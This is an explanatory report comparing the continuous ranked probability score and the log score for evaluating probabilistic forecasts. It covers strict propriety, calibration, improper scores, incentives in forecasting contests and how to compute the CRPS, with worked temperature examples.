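# Choosing between the CRPS and negative log-likelihood to evaluate probabilistic forecasts

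## What is a probabilistic forecast, and how is one scored?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event, instead of a single value. Meteorologists, economists and demographers issue them. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, mention the Bank of England's inflation projections and the United Nations' population forecasts. A scoring rule, or score, is a function that takes the forecast distribution and the value that occurred and returns a number that measures how good the forecast was. For quantities such as temperature, the two most widely used scores are the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called the log score.

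A score is strictly proper if a forecaster can reach the best expected value only by stating the true distribution. Negative log-likelihood is strictly proper for any forecast that has a density. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) lists it among the strictly proper scores, and *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) uses it as the canonical example. The common advice to judge probabilistic forecasts by strictly proper scores such as the CRPS, and not by negative log-likelihood, is therefore loosely worded.

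*Distributional Fitting and Tail Analysis of Lead-Time Compositions* (2026), a study of how far ahead people book on Airbnb, recommends the CRPS as strictly proper and a few sentences later contrasts it with cross-entropy, which is the log score averaged over outcomes. A reader could wrongly conclude that cross-entropy is not strictly proper. The paper's objection is that cross-entropy "blows up" when something happens to which the forecast gave very little probability, which concerns the size of the penalty and not whether the score rewards honest forecasts.

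So the dispute is over which strictly proper score to use. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) notes that the log score works only for forecasts with densities, a major drawback compared with the CRPS. It adds that the log score also has advantages because it depends only on the density at the outcome. *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) says the CRPS is popular because it accepts any type of distribution and has the same unit as the outcome. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) links the recent rise of the CRPS in neural network training partly to known pitfalls of negative log-likelihood.

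### One forecast in four forms

Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow's noon temperature to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. The forecaster can write this forecast down in several ways.

A *density* is probability per degree. In this forecast it is 0.133 per degree at 15 °C and 0.081 at 18 °C. The area under the curve between two temperatures is the probability that the reading falls between them, so the chance of a reading between 14.5 and 15.5 °C is about 13%. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1 and depends on the units. With a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the curve would peak at 1.33. In Fahrenheit, the original forecast would peak at 0.074 instead of 0.133, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller.

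The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), usually written F, gives the probability that the outcome is at or below each value. For this forecast, F(12) = 0.16, F(15) = 0.50 and F(18) = 0.84. A *quantile* is the value at which F reaches a given probability. The 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are 10.1, 13.0, 15.0, 17.0 and 19.9 °C. The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile is the central 90% prediction interval.

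An *ensemble* is a finite set of sampled outcomes, for example 10.4, 12.1, 13.0, 13.9, 14.7, 15.2, 16.1, 16.8, 18.3 and 19.9 °C. In weather forecasting, each member comes from a run of a numerical model of the atmosphere with a different starting state or different model physics. Bayesian statistical models often produce such samples too.

With a formula for the distribution, one can convert freely between these forms. With only an ensemble, one can still estimate the CDF by counting. In the example above, eight of the ten members are at or below 18 °C, so the estimate of F(18) is 0.80, compared with 0.84 in the full distribution. A density is harder to estimate because someone has to choose how to smooth ten points into a curve. Jordan and colleagues warn that the log score can depend heavily on that choice when the outcome falls in the ensemble's tails.

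This matters because many systems produce only one form. TabPFN and TabICLv2, for example, are both recent models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, but TabPFN returns a histogram and TabICLv2 returns a set of quantiles. To compare such models on 101 datasets, *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) had to convert histograms, quantiles, samples and densities into a common histogram format. It also smoothed the forecasts for the scores that need a density. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel caution that a score unsuited to a model's form of output can favour or penalise the model for the wrong reasons.

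### Calibration and sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, which one can measure before knowing any outcomes.

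Neither quality is enough alone. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecaster in Seattle who always predicts the maximum temperature on the coming 4 July using the distribution of past 4 July maxima. This is a climatological forecast, meaning one built from the long-run record. It is calibrated by construction as long as the climate is stable, but it is the same every year and at every lead time, so it is useless for predicting whether the coming 4 July will be warmer than usual.

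The opposite failure is a sharp forecast that is wrong. Suppose a second forecaster also centres tomorrow's temperature on 15 °C but states a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, when the true value is 3 °C. The 90% interval, from 14.2 to 15.8 °C, then contains the outcome on only about 22% of days.

The usual check on calibration is a histogram of F(y), the forecast's CDF evaluated at the outcome y. (Statisticians call this value the probability integral transform, or PIT.) If the temperature turns out to be 18 °C, the original forecast gives F(y) = 0.84. If the forecasts are right, outcomes fall below the 10% quantile on a tenth of days, between the 10% and 20% quantiles on another tenth, and so on up the scale, so that over many days the histogram is flat. Departures from flatness are informative:

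- A U shape often means that the distributions are too narrow, since outcomes keep landing in the tails. The overconfident forecaster above would produce a steep one.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope to one side means that they are biased, too high or too low.

For ensembles, the equivalent is a rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome ranks first, second, third and so on when sorted with the members.

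A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good, however. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 occasions. On each one a computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The number μ stands for everything a forecaster could know about the current state of the weather. Four forecasters competed:

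- The ideal forecaster stated the true distribution, with mean μ and variance 1.
- The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always stated the long-run distribution of outcomes, with mean 0 and variance 2.
- The "unfocused" forecaster stated an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted by one unit, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after the author of a 2001 paper with the original example, picked at random between a forecast half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but a variance of 1.69.

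All four histograms were essentially flat. Hamill's forecaster is the most striking case because every forecast is wrong. The too-high and too-low forecasts together would produce a U-shaped histogram and the over-wide ones a hump, but these cancel almost exactly when pooled. The share of F(y) values below any given level is always within 0.0032 of that level.

### Why the error of the mean cannot judge a distribution

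A simpler method, used by many benchmarks, is to measure how far the mean of each forecast distribution lies from the outcome. Landsgesell and colleagues note that TabArena and TALENT, two prominent comparisons of models for tabular data, rank regression models by measures such as the root mean squared error even when the models produce full distributions.

The squared error of the mean does not depend on the forecast's spread. The two temperature forecasts above, with standard deviations of 3 °C and 0.5 °C, both have a mean of 15 °C, so their errors are identical every day, even though one forecast is right and the other is badly overconfident. The squared error of the mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the same mean as the true distribution also achieves the best expected score.

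The mean can also be a poor description of a correct forecast. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) gives an example with two-peaked data, in which the outcome falls near one of two values. The mean lies between the peaks, and a symmetric interval around it would mostly cover values that rarely occur. For example, a coastal town might be equally likely to have a temperature of 12 °C if the sea breeze arrives or 22 °C if it does not. A forecast of 17 °C minimises the expected squared error, but the temperature is unlikely to be close to 17 °C.

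### From a distribution and an outcome to a number

A score S(F, y) takes the whole distribution F into account. One value of it says little, since a good forecaster will sometimes meet an unlikely outcome, so in practice people compare averages over many cases:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(F_i, y_i)$$

In this report, lower scores are better, as with an error. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their formulas have the opposite sign, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that most of the more recent work treats them as penalties. Two average scores are directly comparable only if they cover the same cases. Some places and seasons are easier to predict than others, so a forecaster with an easy set of days can get a better average without being more skilled.

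The simplest case is an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), for which the forecast is a single probability p. The *Brier score* is the squared difference:

$$\text{Brier}(p, y) = (p - y)^2$$

The temperature forecast gives a 16% chance of more than 18 °C. If the day stays cooler, the Brier score is 0.03, and if it turns out warmer, 0.71. (Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, sum the squared differences over both possibilities, which doubles the number.)

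The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Using natural logarithms, the log score for the same event is −log 0.84 = 0.17 on a cooler day and −log 0.16 = 1.83 on a warmer one. The Brier and log scores differ most when the forecast probabilities are extreme. If a forecaster had given a warmer day zero probability and the day turned out warmer, the Brier score would be 1, the worst possible, and the log score would be infinite.

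For a continuous quantity the density f takes the place of the probability:

$$\text{LogS}(F, y) = -\log f(y)$$

The original temperature forecast scores 2.02 if the reading is 15 °C and 2.52 if it is 18 °C. The overconfident forecast scores much better at 15 °C (0.23) but much worse at 18 °C (18.2). If the true distribution has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the original forecast averages 2.5 in the long run and the overconfident one averages 18.2. The log score therefore distinguishes the two forecasts, which the error of the mean could not do. A log score can be negative because a density can exceed 1, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

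The CRPS is the squared difference between the forecast's CDF and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all possible values.

Both scores respond to calibration and sharpness at once, so they can succeed where the F(y) histogram fails. The results for the four simulated forecasters were as follows.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the 90% interval | Average log score | Average CRPS |
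|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters' intervals contain close to 90% of outcomes, as they should. The climatological forecaster needs intervals about 40% wider than the ideal forecaster's to reach that coverage, and it comes last on both scores.

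In this simulation, the log score and the CRPS rank the forecasters in the same order. Strict propriety doesn't guarantee this agreement, because it ensures only that the true distribution has the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite amount of data. Outside a simulation every forecaster is imperfect, so the choice of score can affect the ranking.

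## Why does a strictly proper score reward honesty, and is negative log-likelihood one?

Negative log-likelihood is strictly proper, and the proof takes only a few lines. Strict propriety means that honesty is rewarded on average, though not necessarily on any single day, and the result holds only within a stated class of distributions. It also assumes that the forecaster's only aim is a low average score.

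### The definition, and a belief of 70%

Suppose that outcomes follow a distribution G and a forecaster states a distribution F. The forecaster's expected score is the average over outcomes drawn from G:

$$S(F, G) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\,[S(F, Y)]$$

The score is *proper* if S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G in the class under consideration, and *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when F = G. It is natural to read G as the true distribution when comparing models, and as the forecaster's private belief when asking what a person should report.

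For a yes-or-no event, calculus is enough to check it. A forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q and reports p. Under the Brier score the penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it stays dry, so the forecaster expects

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The derivative of the expected penalty with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected penalty therefore falls until p reaches q and then rises. Under the log score, the expected penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its derivative is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This has the same sign as 2(p − q), so the expected penalty again has its only minimum at p = q.

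The table gives the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%. The last column is for the absolute difference between p and the outcome, a score that looks just as reasonable.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier score | Log score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
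| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The honest report has the best Brier and log scores in the table, but only on average. If it rains, a report of 90% gets a better Brier score (0.01) than the honest 70% (0.09). The exaggerated report is still worse on average because it scores 0.81 on dry days, which the forecaster expects 30% of the time, while the honest report scores 0.49.

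For a continuous quantity, let the true distribution have density g and the forecast density f. The amount by which the forecast's expected log score exceeds that of the truth is

$$S(F, G) - S(G, G) = \int g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}\,dy$$

This difference in expected score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, as Lindgren (2026) notes in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*. It cannot be negative. For any positive x, log x is at most x − 1, so log(g/f) is at least 1 − f/g. Averaging over g gives at least 1 minus the total area under f, which is at least zero. The divergence is zero only if f and g agree everywhere except on a set of values with no probability. Reporting g therefore gives the lowest expected negative log-likelihood, and no other distribution matches it, so the score is strictly proper. For the two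 temperature forecasts with standard deviations of 3 °C and 0.5 °C, the divergence is 15.7, the gap between their long-run log scores of 2.5 and 18.2.

### Entropy plus divergence

The expected Brier score can be rewritten as q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can do nothing about it. The second is the cost of reporting something other than q. Every proper score splits in this way:

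$$S(F, G) = H(G) + d(F, G)$$

The *entropy* H(G) is the expected score of the true distribution G. The *divergence* d(F, G) is how much the expected score of a forecast F exceeds that entropy, and for a strictly proper score it is zero only when F = G. For the log score, H is the Shannon entropy. For the CRPS, the divergence is the squared difference between the CDFs of F and G, integrated over all values.

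Two average scores are comparable only when they cover the same cases. The entropy term is then the same for both and cancels, so the difference between the scores estimates the difference between their divergences. Strictly proper scores differ in the divergence they assign to a report that departs from the forecaster's belief. For a belief of 70%, reports of 50% and 90% both have a Brier divergence of 0.04, but their log-score divergences are 0.08 and 0.15.

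The same argument can be made geometrically by plotting the entropy against the belief q. For the Brier score, the entropy is the arch q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 when q = 0.5. Each report fixes two penalties, one for rain and one for no rain, so its expected penalty is a straight line in q. The line for a report of 70% runs from 0.49 at q = 0 down to 0.09 at q = 1. It touches the arch at q = 0.7 and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, a score is strictly proper exactly when its entropy is strictly concave, like this arch, and its penalties come from the tangents. Each such curve therefore gives a strictly proper score, and there are infinitely many of them.

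For yes-or-no events, proper scores differ in the decisions they give weight to. Someone who can pay a cost c to avoid a loss of 1 if it rains will do so whenever the forecast probability p exceeds c. Scoring the forecaster by this person's losses would check only whether p fell on the right side of c. Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted sum of such losses over all possible values of c. The Brier score weights all values equally. The log score has weight 1 / (c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as heavy at c = 0.01 as at c = 0.5, so errors near 0 and 1 affect it strongly.

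### Proper for which distributions?

A score is proper relative to a class of forecast distributions. For the log score on a continuous quantity, that class is the distributions with densities. A rainfall forecast that gives a positive probability to exactly zero millimetres is outside this class, unless the density is redefined to allow for probability at a single point.

The CRPS needs no density, but it is strictly proper only among distributions with a finite mean. Some distributions, such as the Cauchy, have tails so heavy that the mean does not exist. If outcomes followed one of these, every forecast would have an infinite expected CRPS, including the true one. The inequality S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) would still hold because both sides would be infinite, but the true distribution would no longer score better than other forecasts. This rarely matters for temperatures, but it could matter for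 quantities such as insurance losses, where very heavy tails are a serious possibility.

A score can also be strictly proper in a small class and merely proper in a larger one. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the mean μ and variance σ² of the forecast:

$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2$$

Lindgren shows that the score's expected value is lowest when both the mean and the variance are right. The mean and variance fully determine a normal distribution, so the score is strictly proper among normal distributions, where it equals twice the log score up to a constant. It is not strictly proper among all distributions with a finite variance, because a normal distribution and a two-peaked one with the same mean and variance receive the same score.

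### What goes wrong with improper scores

The absolute difference in the table is equivalent to the *linear score*, which credits the forecaster with the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability p, the expected absolute difference is 0.7 − 0.4p. This is linear in p, so it is smallest at p = 1. In general, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting 100% when their belief is above 50% and 0% when it is below.

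The same thing happens with densities. Suppose the temperature forecast with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C is exactly right. It gives the outcome an average density of 0.094 per degree. A rival who spreads all the probability evenly between 13.5 and 16.5 °C averages 0.128, although the temperature falls outside that range on 62% of days. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 result by Bernardo that explains the need for the logarithm. Under some regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the density at the outcome, apart from rescaling it or adding a term that the forecaster cannot influence.

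Gneiting and Raftery also tested the point on real forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, using 16,015 cases from the first half of 2000. The five-member ensemble was too narrow, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars against a typical spread of 2.13. They turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor, and found which factor gave the best average score under each scoring rule. For four strictly proper scores, the best factor was between 1.62 (the CRPS) and 2.41 (the log score), which widened the forecasts. For two improper scores, it was close to zero: 0.05 for the linear score and 0.02 for the "probability score", which is the probability the forecast gave to values within one millibar of the outcome. Meteorologists had used the probability score to assess ensembles, and US influenza forecasting contests once used a logarithmic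 relative of it. On these data, optimizing either improper score would have removed nearly all the stated uncertainty from forecasts that already had too little.

Two simple ways of including spread in a squared-error score reward dishonesty. Suppose that lower scores are better, the true variance is 9, and the forecaster has the right mean. The score (y − μ)² + σ², which resembles the familiar sum of squared bias and variance, has an expected value of 9 + σ², so the forecaster does best by claiming σ = 0. The score (y − μ)² / σ² makes errors count for less when the forecaster reports more uncertainty. Its expected value is 9 / σ², which is 1 for the honest σ of 3 but only 0.01 for a σ of 30, so the forecaster can always improve it by claiming a larger σ. The Dawid–Sebastiani score corrects this by adding log σ², which penalizes a large σ. Its expected value is 3.2 for the honest forecast,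 6.8 for σ = 30, and 34.6 for σ = 0.5.

A good forecaster's 95% intervals should contain the outcome 95% of the time, but a forecaster can also reach that figure by giving an infinitely wide interval on 19 days out of 20 and an absurd one that misses the outcome on the twentieth. In a subtler example, Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose volatility depends on its latest value and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps.

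| Method | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the true distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage does not distinguish the methods. Adding average width makes the comparison worse, because the third method then ranks first by shrinking its interval to a single point when the outcome is most uncertain. The interval score, which is proper, ranks the true quantiles first. It adds to the width a penalty for each miss, here 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside the interval.

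Rescaling a proper score can make it improper. Forecasters often report a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by that of a reference forecast. Suppose the reference forecast gives a 20% chance of rain and the forecaster believes the chance is 70%. The reference's Brier score is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it does not, so dividing by it makes an error on a dry day count 16 times as much as the same error on a rainy day. For a single forecast, the forecaster would maximize expected skill by reporting 13%. Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of such hedging becomes negligible over many independent forecasts, but Gneiting and Raftery still class skill scores as improper in general. Subtracting the reference's score instead would keep the score proper, because the forecaster cannot affect the amount subtracted.

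### From Brier to a general theory

According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and he proposed the quadratic score in 1950. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952. In 1956, John McCarthy stated the idea of propriety clearly and described all proper scores for a finite set of outcomes. The term "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

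In 1971 Leonard Savage used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, because he thought people's reports reveal their beliefs when the penalties are right. Matheson and Winkler introduced the CRPS in 1976, 24 years after the log score. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper extended McCarthy's description to almost any kind of outcome and is the usual reference today.

### Do people respond as the theory assumes?

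A fitted model doesn't respond to incentives, so only the inequality that defines a strictly proper score matters in a benchmark. But the people who build and submit models do respond to them, and they are often competing for a prize or a rank rather than a good average score.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own proper score. Such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, so a well-calibrated forecaster can appear overconfident. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple case. One forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8, another believes 0.9, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't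 happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. By reporting 0.95 instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. Their expected Brier score gets slightly worse, from 0.160 to 0.183, but the prize depends only on whose score is better.

Competitors do behave like this. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, told the company that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

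Changing the score does not help. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. A deterministic rule can produce only finitely many results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same result. The theorem is about strict incentives and does not imply that every rule encourages exaggeration. (One that always gave the prize to the first entrant would not, but it would be pointless.)

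To remedy this, Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises with the gap between their own score and the average of the others'. The chance of winning is then a proper score, but the better forecaster often loses. For example, if two forecasters honestly report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 and are judged by the Brier score, the second has only a 51.5% chance of the prize even when the event happens. With many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of choosing the best forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Organisers may not always benefit from honest reports, however. Witkowski and colleagues mention a 2013 model in which the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones, though they point out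 that better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

People also misreport when they have no rivals, but in the opposite direction. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed paying forecasters with a chance of a fixed prize instead of an amount of money, so that honesty would be optimal whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a version based on the quadratic score. They showed students on a screen the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that probability. A student who reported p won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − p)² if the urn was red and 1 − p² if it was blue.

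When the students could see these chances, 41.5% of their reports were false, and 85% of students misreported at least once. When the true probability was not 50%, more than half of the false reports lay between it and 50%. When Danz and colleagues hid the numbers and said only that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, false reports fell to 21.7% and no longer tended towards 50%. In another version, students began without the numbers but learned about them from feedback after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

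Part of the explanation may be that a small lie barely lowers the chance of winning. With a true probability of 80%, reporting 70% cuts the overall chance from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%, which appeals to anyone who likes to hedge. The divergence of the Brier score is the square of the misreport, so it is almost flat near the truth, and the slope of the expected log score is also zero there. Measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported. A calculator that combined the two chances for the students removed the pull to the centre, which suggests that some had trouble combining them on their own. Even with the calculator, a third of reports were still false.

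Ordinary quadratic payments in money had a similar problem. For true probabilities other than 50%, 39.2% of reports were false when students saw the incentives and 25.6% when they did not. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it checks the analysis of the original data and is not a second experiment. Danz and colleagues did not test the log score or the CRPS. The evidence so far suggests that people report more honestly when they are told that honesty is their best strategy than when they are shown the payoffs that make it so.

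## What does the CRPS measure, and how is it calculated?

The CRPS measures how far the forecast's CDF lies from the CDF of a perfect forecast, which would jump from 0 to 1 at the outcome. For a forecast F and an outcome y, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. Two other formulas give the same value for any forecast with a finite mean, and each suits a different way of writing down a forecast.

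### Three formulas for one score

Suppose an ensemble has three members, 1, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 3. The ensemble's CDF, F, rises by a third at each member. At any threshold z, F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below z. The squared difference in the formula is the Brier score for that yes-or-no event, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

| Threshold z | Forecast probability of an outcome at or below z | Did it happen? | Brier score |
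|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 1/3 | No | 1/9 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 2/3 | No | 4/9 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 2/3 | Yes | 1/9 |

Each range is one unit wide, so the CRPS is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 0.667. Thresholds below 1 and above 4 add nothing because the forecast is certain and correct there.

The second formula uses quantiles. Let x_τ be the forecast quantile at level τ. The *quantile loss*, or pinball loss, charges τ for each unit by which the outcome lies above the quantile and 1 − τ for each unit by which it lies below. At the 90% level, an outcome one unit above the quantile costs 0.9 and an outcome one unit below costs 0.1, so a forecaster does best by naming a value that the outcome will exceed only 10% of the time. The CRPS is twice the average of this loss over all levels:

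$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \left(\mathbf{1}\{y \le x_\tau\} - \tau\right)(x_\tau - y)\, d\tau$$

In the example, the quantile is 1 for levels up to a third, 2 for levels up to two thirds, and 4 above that. These three ranges contribute 1/9, 1/6 and 1/18 to the average, which is therefore 1/3. Doubling it gives 0.667 again.

The third formula needs only distances:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

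Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, which for the ensemble is (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.333. Subtracting the second term gives credit for spread. The average distance between members, when each is paired with every member including itself, is also 1.333, and half of that is 0.667. The CRPS is the first term minus the second, which is 0.667. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median, because the median has the smallest expected distance from the outcome.

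### Absolute error and the unit of the score

If a forecast puts all its probability on one value x, its CRPS is the absolute error |x − y|, where y is the observed value. For this reason, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the CRPS as a generalization of the absolute error. We can therefore use it to compare a single-valued forecast with a full distribution on the same scale.

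The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. The squared difference between the CDFs has no unit, so integrating it over temperature in degrees gives a score in degrees. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8, which leaves the percentage difference between two forecasts' average scores unchanged. The same switch adds 0.59, the natural logarithm of 1.8, to every log score. This preserves the differences between forecasts' log scores but changes the percentage differences, so a "10% better log score" means little for a continuous quantity.

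Because the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, large quantities can dominate an average. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) simulated perfect forecasts in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* and found that the average CRPS rose steeply with the variability of the outcome, while the log score rose much more slowly. An average over US states therefore depends mostly on the large ones. Bracher and colleagues think this is reasonable for epidemics, since forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Finding out which model works best in a typical state would require rescaling the outcomes first or looking at the states separately.

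### Why the CRPS is strictly proper

Recall that the expected Brier score for a yes-or-no event is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². At the threshold z, the true probability q is G(z) and the forecast probability p is F(z). Adding up over all thresholds gives the expected CRPS:

$$S(F, G) = \int G(z)\,(1 - G(z))\,dz + \int (F(z) - G(z))^2\,dz$$

The first integral is the entropy, which is finite if the true distribution has a finite mean. The second is the divergence, which is zero if the two CDFs are equal everywhere and positive otherwise, so the CRPS is strictly proper.

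The earlier example had two temperature forecasts centred on 15 °C, with a true standard deviation of 3 °C. The correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 1.69 °C. The overconfident one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, has an expected CRPS of 2.14 °C, so its divergence is 0.45 °C.

This divergence is symmetric, so if the true standard deviation were 0.5 °C and the forecaster said 3 °C, the loss would again be 0.45 °C. The log score's divergence is 15.7 in the earlier case and 1.3 in this one. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, the only proper scores with a symmetric divergence are *kernel scores*, which have the form of the third formula above with a suitable measure of distance. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, is another kernel score.

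### The formula for a normal forecast

For many common distributions one can solve the integral exactly. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ be the number of standard deviations between the mean and the outcome. Then

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right]$$

where Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the scores of a standard normal forecast, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, for three outcomes.

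| Outcome | Absolute error of the mean | CRPS | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.44 | 5.42 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.44 | 18.92 |

Even when the outcome equals the mean, the CRPS is above zero, because the forecast also gave probability to other values. Far from the mean, it is almost exactly the absolute error minus 0.56σ. Moving the outcome from 3 to 6 adds 3.00 to the CRPS and 13.5 to the negative log-likelihood, which for a normal forecast grows with the square of the distance. (For forecasts with heavier tails it grows more slowly.)

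For any forecast, moving the outcome by one unit changes the CRPS by at most one unit, because the slope of the score with respect to the outcome y is 2F(y) − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The slope is zero where F(y) = 0.5, so a given forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome equals the forecast's median. It gets its best log score when the outcome equals the mode, the point with the highest density. The median and mode coincide for a normal forecast but differ for skewed forecasts, such as those for rainfall or case counts.

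For the correct temperature forecast, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, the CRPS is 0.70 °C if the reading is 15 °C and 1.81 °C if it is 18 °C. For the overconfident forecast, it is 0.12 °C and 2.72 °C. The corresponding log scores are 2.02 and 2.52 for the correct forecast, and 0.23 and 18.2 for the overconfident one. Both scores are lower, and therefore better, for the overconfident forecast at 15 °C and for the correct one at 18 °C, but a single bad day raises the average CRPS far less than the average log score.

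### Calculating the CRPS from samples

Jordan and colleagues list exact formulas for more than twenty families of distributions, including the gamma, log-normal and Poisson. For other forecasts, one usually draws a sample and treats it as an ensemble. The third formula then compares every pair of members, which for 20,000 draws means 400 million distances. A faster method is to sort the members first, so that x₍₁₎ is the smallest of m members and x₍ₘ₎ the largest:

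$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(x_{(i)} - y\right)\left(m\,\mathbf{1}\{y < x_{(i)}\} - i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The result is the same, but computing time grows roughly as m log m instead of m². For the ensemble of 1, 2 and 4, the three terms of the sum are 1, 1.5 and 0.5. They total 3, and multiplying by 2/9 gives 0.667.

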